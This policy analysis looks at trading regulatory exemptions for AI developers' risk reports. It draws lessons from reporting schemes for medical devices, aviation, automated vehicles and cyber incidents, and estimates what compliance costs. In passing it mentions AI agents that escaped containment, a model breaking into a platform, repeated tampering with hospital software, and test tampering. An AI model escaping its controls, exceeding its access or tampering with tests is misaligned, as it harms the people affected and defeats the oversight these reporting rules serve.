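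In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed relief from state rules on frontier models for developers that voluntarily gave the federal government access to their models. This differs from the "every available exemption" position because nobody would have had to report, and the relief would have applied to safety rules themselves. As described above, no federal agency can waive a state law, so Congress would have had to pass a statute.

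| Proposal | What the developer provides | What it receives | Can injured people still sue it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese draft, Article 66 | Participation in a supervised pilot | Easier rules, incentives or relief from liability | Unclear |
| Chinese draft, Article 93 | An effective compliance system, cooperation and correction | Lower penalties or none | Yes |
| SANDBOX Act | An application, progress reports and incident reports | Waivers of federal regulations for up to ten years | Yes |
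| RISE Act | A public model card and specification | Immunity for errors in professional use | Mostly not for those errors |
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Certification by a private body | Civil immunity | Not for harm the immunity covers |
| SB 813, May 2025 version | Certification by a private body | A presumption of reasonable care | Yes |
| OpenAI's 2025 request | Voluntary federal access to its models | Relief from state frontier rules | Depends on the federal statute |

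### Would exemptions make reports more honest?

A developer that would lose an exemption by not reporting should be more willing to report. Whether the exemption also makes the report honest depends mainly on how likely officials are to notice an omission.

Suppose a developer finds a dangerous capability in its new model. Reporting it would cost the developer D = $20 million, mostly through a delayed release and extra safeguards. The exemption is worth E = $30 million. If the developer leaves the finding out of its report, officials discover the omission with probability q. If they do, the developer loses the whole exemption and pays a fine of F = $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53. All these figures except the fine are invented.

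A candid developer ends up with E − D. One that hides the finding expects (1 − q)E − qF. Candour pays when the first is larger, which simplifies to

D < q(E + F)

| Chance of detection (q) | Expected loss from hiding the finding, fine only | Expected loss, fine and exemption | Does candour pay with the exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.1 million | $3.1 million | No |
| 0.4 | $0.4 million | $12.4 million | No |
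| 0.7 | $0.7 million | $21.7 million | Yes |
| 1 | $1 million | $31 million | Yes |

With only the fine, a developer never saves money by being candid, because even certain detection costs it only $1 million. Adding the exemption makes candour worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 20/31, or about 65%. That is a real improvement, but omissions are hard to spot in a summary, so 65% is a high detection rate to require.

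A missing report is far easier to detect. If officials know who has to file, q is close to 1, so filing is worthwhile as long as preparing the report costs less than $31 million. The exemption therefore gives the developer a strong reason to file but a much weaker reason to include the bad news.

The calculation also assumes that a candid developer keeps its exemption. But an official who reads that a model has a dangerous capability may hesitate to relax any rule that applies to it. If r is the chance that candour itself costs the developer its exemption, the condition becomes

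D < q(E + F) − rE

At q = 0.7 and r = 0.1, the right side falls from $21.7 million to $18.7 million, and the developer again gains by hiding the finding. Any r above about 6% reverses the result. Officials can't promise never to withdraw a waiver because of a reported finding, since some findings should lead them to do so. They can reduce the problem by granting exemptions only from rules that don't protect people against the risks in the report.

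Late discovery also weakens the threat. If the $30 million exemption lasts two years and its value accrues evenly, a company caught after 18 months has only $7.5 million of it left to lose. Even if detection were certain, the company would then lose only $8.5 million including the fine, less than the $20 million cost of candour. Requiring the company to repay what it had already gained would restore the full threat, but the SANDBOX Act provides only for revocation.

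E and F have the same effect in the formula, so a larger fine could encourage honest reporting as well as an exemption does, without relaxing any rule. The EU's maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover. At q = 0.1, the expected fine is $30 million, and the company is better off reporting honestly even without an exemption. In practice, regulators seldom impose the maximum, and legislators may find it easier to offer exemptions than to threaten fines that large. Still, anyone who defends exemptions as a way to encourage honesty should explain why a larger fine wouldn't work as well.

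The formula leaves out other reasons for companies to be candid, which could matter more than the money. These include their reputations, their employees' consciences, and the chance that an employee will tell officials what a report omitted.

### Faster deployment, and who pays for it

Exemptions give developers an incentive to report, but they can also lift rules that keep useful products from people who need them. Cruz's example is AI diagnostic tools that help stroke patients recover, and Kraus accepts that when rules slow innovation, "real people bear real costs". Some rules also make little sense for AI because officials wrote them for something else, such as a vehicle with a human driver.

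Supporters can also argue that a waiver is a cautious way to change a rule, because officials can see what happens without the rule before they repeal it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* notes that Utah has had a regulatory sandbox for all industries since 2021 and that more than fifty countries have set up sandboxes for financial technology. Sandboxes are therefore popular with governments, but this doesn't show that they work for frontier AI.

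These are good reasons to change particular rules, but not to exempt a company from a rule because it has filed a report about something else. A model found unable to help anyone make a pathogen may still treat borrowers unfairly or brake too late for a cyclist. That makes it hard to defend granting every available exemption to developers that report. Officials should relax an outdated lending rule for every lender, but a risk report is no reason to remove a rule that protects borrowers.

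Exemptions would also take protections away from borrowers, patients and pedestrians, who have no part in the deal that developers and the government make when they trade exemptions for reports. Preserving the right to sue helps only partly, because lawsuits are slow and expensive and come after the injury, while many of the waived rules exist to prevent one. A waiver may also make a lawsuit harder to win, because the injured person can no longer point to a rule that the company broke.

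Favouritism is a serious danger when officials have wide discretion. In *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*, the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, warns that the SANDBOX Act would let the White House make "sweetheart" deals with large companies that could afford political influence. The warning is partly speculative, but the bill does let the same White House office propose a waiver and make the final decision on it. If every developer that reported got the exemption by default, officials would have less freedom to reward friends, though they could still favour a company by declining to revoke its exemption.

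The default would create a different unfairness, between large and small companies. Reporting duties apply mostly to large developers, so exempting those that report would help the largest companies and leave their smaller competitors with all the old rules. A start-up selling a medical product built on a small model would have to follow the ordinary procedure, while a company with a frontier model could skip it. Letting small companies report voluntarily would narrow the gap, but many would have little to report because their models pose no catastrophic risk.

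Exemptions also tend to outlast the reasons for them. A company that has built a product around a waiver will lobby to keep it, and its customers may join in. The SANDBOX Act reinforces this by making renewal the default. It also requires the White House office to send Congress a yearly list of rules to amend or repeal, which Congress would consider through a fast procedure. According to Kraus, this procedure avoids committee delays and the Senate filibuster, and Congress can use it to replace outdated rules as well as remove them. But he notes that the bill does nothing to encourage replacement. Driverless cars, for example, probably need different safety rules, and leaving them with none would be a mistake.

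### Conditions, expiry and revocation

A narrower bargain could keep some of the benefits. Most importantly, officials would waive a rule only if the report contained evidence relevant to that rule. For example, a company might ask to be exempted from a rule requiring staff to review every loan application its model rejects. Officials could reasonably agree if the company sent them the model's error rates for different groups of borrowers, kept human review for a random sample of rejections, and let them inspect the records. A report on cyberattacks and pathogens would be irrelevant to the request.

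The company should also have to carry insurance, so that anyone harmed by the exemption can be compensated even if the company has failed. The Chinese scholars' draft encourages AI companies to buy liability insurance and lets injured people claim directly from the insurer. If officials made insurance a condition of a waiver, the company would bear more of the cost of its experiment, and the insurer would have a reason to check what the company tells the government.

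Two years is too long for a waiver on a model that the developer retrains every few months, though it is reasonable for a consumer product that changes slowly. A waiver should end early if the developer substantially changes the model, and renewal should require new evidence that the exemption is still safe. Under the SANDBOX Act, officials would instead have to renew a waiver unless they found a reason not to. The Act's 12-year limit on the whole programme helps, but a waiver could run for most of that time.

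Officials have to be able to revoke an exemption quickly when people are in danger. The SANDBOX Act gives a company at least 30 days to correct a breach before it can lose its waiver. That is fair for a late progress report, but an unsafe product could injure many people in 30 days. Officials could instead suspend the waiver immediately and let the company appeal afterwards. If they found the company had hidden a known risk, they could also require it to repay the value of the exemption.

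None of this works unless officials have a good chance of noticing omissions. They could raise that chance by rerunning a random sample of a company's tests, as the EU's AI Office already has the power to do. They could also publish each waiver with their reasons and offer the same terms to any competitor in the same position. The SANDBOX Act would do this for waivers that the White House office itself proposes, by publishing them in the Federal Register and letting other companies apply for them.

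Governments can offer some relief without waiting for a system like this. They can accept one report in place of several that contain the same information. They can also reduce fines for companies that discover, promptly report and correct their own mistakes, much as Article 93 would allow. Neither measure removes a protection that borrowers or patients rely on.

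## What happened when other industries granted reporting exemptions?

No government has yet offered AI developers wide exemptions in exchange for risk reports, so the best evidence on how this might work comes from other industries. US regulators have relaxed reporting duties or related rules for medical-device makers, aviation workers and automated-vehicle companies, and Congress has promised similar relief to operators of critical infrastructure. The results have varied: pilots have kept reporting their own mistakes under the aviation scheme for fifty years, while the medical-device scheme kept millions of reports of injuries and malfunctions out of a public database.

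### Medical devices: summaries outside the public database

A US manufacturer that learns its medical device may have killed or seriously injured someone must report the event to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days. It must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE, where doctors, patients and researchers can look for problems with a particular device.

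From 1997, the FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting Program let manufacturers ask for an exemption covering specified events with a specified device. Manufacturers with an exemption sent the FDA a quarterly summary of those events instead of individual reports. The summaries did not appear in MAUDE. Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, wrote in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the agency had granted 108 exemptions. He explained that the events were well-known risks, often already described on labels, and that reviewing them in bulk left staff more time for new dangers.

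The exemptions covered far more events than the public knew. In March 2019, Kaiser Health News reported that manufacturers had used them for at least 1.1 million reports since 2016, according to MedTech Dive. For 2016, Kaiser Health News found 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions in the public database, MAUDE, and nearly 10,000 malfunction reports outside it, so MAUDE held less than 1% of the total.

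The FDA released the hidden data that June, which contained more than 6 million reports, an average of over 55,000 per exemption. *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that more than 350,000 of them concerned apparent injuries from breast implants.

The FDA had received all of this information, so the exemption's main effect was to keep it from everyone else. A surgeon choosing a stapler can be unaware of a problem that officials and manufacturers know well, though officials may have thought that a familiar problem needed no further publicity. A known malfunction also poses a new danger when it becomes ten times as common.

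The programme ended in 2019, when the FDA revoked the last 13 exemptions, which covered dental implants, implantable defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes. Shuren describes this as the end of a gradual wind-down. In 2017 the FDA had begun requiring a public "companion" report with the number of events in each quarterly summary. But the revocations came three months after the Kaiser Health News story and seven months after ICIJ's investigation, so public pressure probably hastened them. Lenz (2019), in *FDA Updates MDR Program in an Effort to Increase Transparency*, notes that the released data came only in compressed files, one for each year, and that the searchable companion reports went back only to 2017.

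The FDA still lets manufacturers summarise some malfunctions every quarter, but it publishes the summaries in its MAUDE database. Manufacturers can't use summaries for deaths or serious injuries, and the FDA can demand individual reports. The agency therefore kept much of the reduction in staff time without hiding the malfunctions from the public.

This supports the earlier suggestion that AI developers report minor, frequent events, such as test tampering, as totals. It also suggests that governments should publish the totals, which California won't do for its internal-use summaries. AI has fewer well-understood failures. A manufacturer may sell the same pacemaker for years, while a developer may replace a model within months. A familiar fault may also be more dangerous in a more capable model.

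### Aviation: no penalty for an honest mistake

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

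The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System now works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a confidential report about an unsafe event.
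2. NASA's analysts read the report, remove the details that would identify anyone, and return a stamped strip with the reporter's name on it as proof of filing.
3. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it. They also put many of the anonymised reports in a public database.
4. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, the reporter can produce the strip. The FAA can still record the violation, but it doesn't impose a fine or suspend the person's licence.

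The FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46 sets the conditions for this relief. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. The person must also have filed a report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. Separately, FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

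Aviation workers have filed more than two million reports since 1976, and in recent years NASA has received roughly 100,000 a year. The system's effect on safety is harder to show. Accident rates have fallen sharply since the 1970s, but airlines also got better engines, collision-avoidance equipment and instruments that warn of approaching terrain. Researchers also can't tell from the reports how often a mistake occurs, because people choose whether to file. The best evidence that the system helped is the thousands of alerts NASA has sent out about hazards such as confusing charts and faulty equipment, many of which officials would otherwise have discovered later or only after an accident.

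The incentive is strong because a report costs the pilot almost nothing. Suppose a pilot strays from her assigned altitude. The FAA has a 2% chance of noticing, and a suspension would cost her $20,000 in pay. By filing, she avoids an expected loss of

0.02 × $20,000 = $400

for perhaps half an hour's work. An AI developer that reports a dangerous capability may have to delay a release, which is why the one in the earlier example needed a high chance of detection before honesty paid. Relief from penalties should therefore work better for incidents that are already over, such as an escape that engineers have contained, than for findings that would hold up a product.

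Other parts of the design are harder to copy. The FAA's relief protects individuals, while the AI laws mostly place duties on companies. An engineer whose mistake let a model escape may fear her employer more than the state, and a waiver of government penalties wouldn't protect her job. Anonymity is also difficult when only a few companies build frontier models. If a report described an unreleased model breaking into a well-known platform, people in the industry would know which company it was about even with the name removed.

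The aviation system also supplements mandatory reports. Airlines must still notify accident investigators of crashes and certain serious incidents. A similar channel for AI would be most useful for the near misses that state laws don't cover.

### Automated vehicles: design exemptions alongside crash reports

Automated vehicles are the closest match to the proposed bargain for AI because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) both exempts vehicles from its rules and requires reports on how they perform. Under its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, 106 named manufacturers, developers and operators must now report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving under set conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays alert.

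The exemptions concern vehicle design. Federal standards require equipment such as mirrors, which a robotaxi may not need. Under the ordinary procedure, a manufacturer can apply to sell up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year, typically for two years. If the design is unconventional, the manufacturer generally has to show that the vehicle would be at least as safe overall as a compliant one. In 2020, NHTSA granted such an exemption to Nuro for a small delivery vehicle with no driver's seat, on the condition that Nuro report regularly on how the vehicles performed.

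A separate exemption programme covers vehicles for research and demonstrations. NHTSA announced an expansion of it on 24 April 2025, the same day it loosened the crash-reporting order (Sidley, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*). The programme had been open only to imported vehicles, and the change let in those built in the United States (Mayer Brown, 2025). NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the two changes would let manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process while still advancing safety" (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). That August, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox became the first to receive a demonstration exemption for American-built vehicles.

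The new reporting rules took effect on 16 June 2025. The table draws on NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a 2026 filing in which the agency asked to continue the reporting for three more years.

| Rule | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with a death, a hospital visit or an injured pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days, update only if there is important new information |
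| Minor crash of an automated driving system | Always reported, monthly | Reported monthly in narrower cases, such as damage likely to exceed $1,000 |
| Level 2 crash in which a tow truck removed a vehicle but nothing worse happened | Reported | Not reported |
| Month with nothing to report | Company confirms this | No filing |
| Crash that several companies know about | Each company reports | Usually one company reports |
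| Estimated work for all companies | 31,319 hours a year | 19,208 hours a year |

NHTSA's changes cut the estimated reporting work by 39%, but the agency still expects 9,574 reports a year. It based the changes on four years of reading reports. Investigators had learned little from duplicate reports, which sometimes confused them. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Companies usually contacted officials directly about the most serious crashes anyway.

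That is a reasonable way to shorten a reporting rule, because the agency knew which reports it had used. It also raises the question of whether the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois are much use if nobody reads the reports until the following week. But a late report could do more damage in AI, because an escaped AI agent may still be running, whereas a crashed car has stopped moving. The deadline should match what officials can do in that time, and they should have enough staff to do it.

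The order remains in effect. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, it was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule before then. In March 2026, the agency instead asked for comments on the three-year extension and received 14, most supportive. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, for example, called mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's safety work. Several commenters wanted changes, but NHTSA left the order unchanged.

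The public can download most of the data every month. NHTSA's guide to the order, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, explains that companies can ask to keep only three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Outside researchers often need the last two most. Companies also don't have to report how far their vehicles have driven, so the data can't show whose vehicles crash more often per mile.

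A manufacturer whose cars send it detailed data will also learn of and report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness, as the Marlow-2 example showed.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. About three weeks after the crash, California's motor-vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said that Cruise hadn't told it about the dragging, and that it had learned of it from another government agency. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports to NHTSA.

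Losing its permits stopped Cruise's driverless service in California, which probably hurt the company more than the fine did. But the omission was relatively easy to detect because the victim was badly injured on a public street and there was a video. An AI developer that omits a worrying test from a summary may leave no comparable evidence, so the threat of losing an exemption would deter it less.

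### Cyber incidents: one report in place of two

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 contains an exemption that has not yet helped anyone, because the reporting duty has not begun. The Act will require covered operators in sectors such as energy, health and finance to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and to report ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect.

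Many of these companies already report incidents to other federal agencies, so Congress included an exception. Under the U.S. Code, a company need not report to CISA if it must give another federal agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar time. CISA and the other agency must first have an agreement and a way to share the reports. Each later update must meet the same conditions. Under the proposed rule, a company that used the exception would still have to preserve its data and records (CISA, 2024).

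This exemption should appeal to anyone worried about duplicate AI reports, because officials would receive the same facts from one filing. But the reports must be "similar", and neither a hospital's breach report nor a listed company's disclosure to investors would clearly qualify. Under federal health-privacy rules, a hospital may have up to 60 days to report a large breach of patient data, far longer than 72 hours. A listed company generally has four business days to disclose a cyber incident, counted from when it decides that the incident is material.

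CISA proposed the detailed rules in April 2024, in *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*. According to Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, the agency didn't name any existing requirement that would satisfy the exception. It also didn't intend to define "substantially similar" information in the final rule. Even where the agencies had an agreement, a company would have to compare the contents and timing of each report (JD Supra, *CISA Posts Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Under CIRCIA*). A company dealing with a cyberattack might reasonably decide that filing twice was safer.

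The rule itself is more than a year late, as Congress gave CISA until October 2025 to finish it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025) reported the first delay, and in July 2026 the administration set a new target of September. CISA sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). At that point the final text wasn't public, and only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a law firm's guide from October, predicted that arguments over duplicate reporting would continue during the review.

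Much of the dispute has been about which incidents to report. Congress set a minimum definition, which includes a "substantial loss" of a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and left CISA to write the full definition. CISA's proposal covers such a loss, a serious effect on safety, a significant disruption of operations, and some attacks through a supplier. Each depends on a word such as "substantial" or "serious". An incident could also count if it affected only a company's office systems, and not the power plant or pipeline that made the company critical.

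A small change of wording would affect many companies. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover up to 316,244 organisations and produce 210,525 reports over 11 years, costing industry $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Companies submitted hundreds of comments, and at meetings in June 2026 several participants warned that the agency would receive more trivial reports than it could handle. CISA asked them to suggest better wording. That was a fair request, but it shows that the definition was still far from settled more than four years after the law passed.

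Khan sees the same danger in the "critical safety incident" that OpenAI's federal blueprint would make reportable. Lawmakers have one advantage with AI, because their definition has to work for only a few developers, not for 316,244 organisations as different as hospitals and dams. The states avoided the delay by writing their definitions into the statutes. California's took effect within about three months of the governor's signature, but it left out most escapes that hurt nobody. CISA may end up with a better definition, but it has gone more than four years without mandatory reports from private companies under the law.

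Lawmakers could avoid both problems by listing a few clear-cut events in the statute, such as the theft of model weights, and letting an agency add others later. Developers would then have to report the listed events from the start.

CISA's delay with its rule also points to a risk in preemption. If the Commerce Department were as late in setting up the FRONTIER Act's channel for incident reports, the gap of almost six months described earlier could last a year and a half or more.

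### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | What the relief removes | Who can see the reports | How the relief can end | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, 1997–2019 | Individual reports in a public database | The FDA, with public totals from 2017 | The FDA can revoke it | More than 6 million reports out of public view |
| Aviation, since 1976 | The penalty for an inadvertent violation | NASA, and the public without names | It excludes deliberate acts and recent violators | More than 2 million reports |
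| Automated vehicles | Design standards | NHTSA, and the public with some redactions | It expires, and NHTSA can end it early | About 9,600 crash reports expected a year |
| Cyber incidents | A duplicate report to CISA | Federal agencies only | It depends on an agreement between agencies | No exemption in use |

Waiving penalties can bring officials information they would otherwise never receive, as it did in aviation, but waiving reports deprives someone of information. That can be harmless if the lost reports are duplicates, as many of the vehicle reports were, but officials need to know what they are giving up. NHTSA had read the vehicle reports before it cut them, whereas the device exemptions left doctors and researchers unable to know what was missing.

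The cyber law combines relief from penalties with confidentiality. The U.S. Code exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests and limits how far officials can use a company's report to regulate that company. Developers might be franker about AI incidents under similar terms. But the relief should cover only the event reported, not a failure to report it, because otherwise Cruise could have left the dragging out of its report without a penalty.

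Wide access to reports makes it more likely that somebody will act on them. The cyber law is stricter about sharing than any of the state AI laws, since CISA will have to pass each report to the relevant federal agencies within 24 hours. Sharing matters for AI because the officials who receive a report often lack the power to fix the problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing regulators could deal with some of the harms that an AI reporting system uncovers, perhaps without new powers. But those regulators need to see the reports. For example, if a model had repeatedly tampered with hospital software, a report that stayed with California's disaster agency would be of little use to the FDA.

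Whether regulators withdraw relief also depends on who can see the data. The FDA could have revoked a device exemption at any time, but the programme lasted 22 years, partly because few outsiders knew enough to object. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks because another agency had told it what was missing. Aviation relies less on officials' judgment, because a pilot who commits another violation within five years doesn't qualify for a second waiver. An AI law could copy that rule by waiving the fine for a developer's first honest mistake but not for a repeat.

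None of these industries tested the broadest proposal for AI, in which filing a report would bring every available exemption from other rules. The relief always concerned the activity or product in the report. A pilot who reported an altitude mistake got no relief from tax law, and Nuro still had to report crashes after it was exempted from the mirror requirement. Aviation is a precedent for something narrower than that proposal and probably more useful, a body with no power to punish that receives reports of near misses and publishes what it learns.

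## Do reporting duties slow innovation?

Writing risk reports probably costs the largest AI developers well under 1% of what they spend, but nobody has measured it. Official estimates cover paperwork hours or the government's expenses, but not delays. Economists have found that some other regulations reduced innovation and investment, although those regulations required companies to do much more than write reports.

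A reporting duty could slow a developer down in five ways:

- Staff time: engineers and lawyers who write reports have less time for other work. The tests behind a report cost more than the writing, but the law adds that cost only if the developer would otherwise have skipped them.
- Delayed release: a developer may hold back a finished model until its report is ready. A release-day deadline might have cost Google three weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose model card came out that late, or nothing if staff had started writing earlier.
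- Leaked secrets: if competitors can learn a training method from a report, a developer has less reason to invest in finding one.
- Legal exposure: a company may spend more on lawyers, or drop a project, because a false or late report could bring a fine.
- Avoidance: a developer may train a smaller model or put off growing its sales to stay below a threshold.

Reports could also help innovation. A hospital may buy a model more readily if it can read how the developer tested it. One developer's warning can save others from repeating an expensive mistake, though the state laws do little to spread such warnings because they keep incident reports confidential. Officials with better evidence can also write narrower rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that disclosure and incident reporting give governments and the public more evidence on capabilities and risks. NHTSA learned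 from four years of car crash reports which ones it could do without. But better evidence can also lead to stricter rules, as it did when California responded to the escaped agents of 2026.

### What officials have estimated

The most direct US estimate is in the 2024 proposed rule *Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, where the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security expected reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. That is about 333 hours per company if 15 had to report, or 1,000 if five did. For comparison, NHTSA's latest estimate for crash reporting works out to about 181 hours for each of the 106 companies named in its order.

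The bureau gave no dollar figure. At an assumed $200 an hour, its 5,000 hours would cost the industry $1 million a year, or about $67,000 for each of 15 companies.

That figure is probably too low for today's laws. The bureau wanted a short notification every quarter, followed by answers to its questions within 30 days, but not a published safety framework or a public report on each model. It also gave no breakdown of the 5,000 hours and did not estimate the cost of testing, delay or leaks, even though it called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

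The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists the bill's costs to the state but gives no figure for developers. The Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff. The state also expected to spend $2.5 million on planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster unrelated to risk reporting. The state's estimate looks out of date, because it is based on the Department of Justice reviewing incident reports that the final bill sends to the Office of Emergency Services.

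The bill's supporters, quoted in the same analysis, called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". That was more accurate for the frameworks and transparency reports than for the internal-use summaries, which were new.

There appears to be no official estimate of what New York's RAISE Act will cost developers, and developers don't appear to have published their own compliance costs for 2026. For a company that already complies in California, the added cost should come mostly from a more detailed framework and a faster incident procedure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* doesn't cover the time, staff and resources that reporting on internal models would take, but calls for research on them. It suggests that a developer could save some work by basing a public report on the confidential summaries it already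 writes, with the sensitive parts removed.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites much larger estimates for the EU AI Act. According to these, compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, and add as much as 17% to development costs. The paper presents the two figures as equivalent, but they match only if development costs about €2.4 million, a tiny budget for a frontier developer.

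The 17% comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. It assumed that a typical system cost €170,000 to build and that compliance would cost about €29,000 if the company had no suitable procedures already. The calculation did not include frontier models. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models after the Commission made its proposal. Applying the 17% to a developer that spends $10 billion would give a compliance bill of $1.7 billion, enough to employ 3,400 people at $500,000 each, which is more than any reporting duty needs.

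### The cost for a large and a small developer

Much of the cost of reporting is fixed, since a framework takes about as long to write for a small company as for a large one. The table compares a developer that spends $10 billion a year with one that spends $100 million. The cost of the full programme is made up of 12 staff at $500,000 each and $2 million for outside evaluators and auditors. All the figures are invented except the Commerce Department's hours.

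| Yearly cost | Amount | Share of $10 billion | Share of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce estimate: 333 hours at $200 | $67,000 | 0.0007% | 0.07% |
| One employee for the basic duties | $500,000 | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| Full programme | $8 million | 0.08% | 8% |

The full programme would hardly affect the larger company, but it would cost the smaller one as much as 16 engineers. The law accounts for only part of that cost, because serious developers test their models anyway. If both companies would have spent three-quarters of the money without a law, reporting adds $2 million for each, which is 0.02% for the larger company and 2% for the smaller one.

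In the United States, the smaller company would rarely face the full programme. Its revenue would probably be below the states' threshold for large developers, and $100 million may not pay for training a model with more than 10^26 operations. It could face the full duties in the EU, where the compute threshold is lower and there is no revenue test.

Fines follow the same pattern. A $1 million penalty in California is 0.01% of the larger developer's spending, and small developers are exempt. In the EU, a company with €30 million in turnover could in theory be fined €15 million, half of a year's sales. Officials must keep fines proportionate, so they would be unlikely to impose that much, but a small company's lawyers would still have to plan for it.

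A delay could cost much more than the staff. If a new model would bring the larger developer an extra $50 million in profit every week, a two-week delay caused by its report would cost the company $100 million, more than 12 times the cost of the full programme. Some of that profit would be delayed rather than lost, but in a fast-moving market a rival might win the customers first.

SB 53 does not require officials to approve a model, so a well-organised company can avoid most reporting delays by writing the report while it tests the model. The EU Code is more likely to cause delays because a company that signs it must not proceed while the risk is unacceptable. But such a delay also protects the public, so it would be misleading to count it only as a drawback.

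Software may change these figures. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that AI systems are becoming too large and changeable for human experts to check by hand, so developers will have to automate compliance. That could raise costs at first. Small companies would benefit if they could buy the tools instead of building them, but a tool that fills in a report is of little use unless someone at the company checks that the contents are true.

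### Evidence from other regulations

The best-known study of regulatory thresholds and innovation concerns France, where many labour rules apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2021), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used administrative records and measured innovation by patents. The share of firms that innovated fell sharply just below 50 employees. Firms just below the threshold also responded less when demand for their products rose, probably because growing would have brought them under the rules.

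The economists then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules worked like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduced total innovation by about 5.4%. The loss was in incremental improvements. Firms near the threshold were no less likely to produce radical inventions, perhaps because an important invention is worth the cost of crossing the threshold.

AI developers have a similar incentive near a revenue threshold, but it should matter less. Suppose crossing $500 million in annual revenue adds $8 million in reporting costs, and the company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit. It needs another

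$8 million / 0.2 = $40 million

in revenue to cover the cost, so it would rather stop at $500 million than finish the year at $530 million. However, a company that doubles its revenue every year grows by that much in about six weeks. A French manufacturer might stay at 49 workers for years, while a successful AI company would have to turn away customers to stay where it was.

Compute thresholds are easier to avoid. A developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.5 × 10^25, about a tenth less, and probably lose little capability. This would therefore do little harm to innovation but much more to oversight, because the state reporting laws would not apply to the model. *Red Teaming AI Policy* predicts that high compliance costs combined with heavy penalties will encourage "avoision", conduct on the border between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion.

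In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture-capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. In an early version of the study, they estimated that the number of EU deals fell by 17.6% relative to American ones, and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6%. These estimates cover only the first months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how officials would apply the law.

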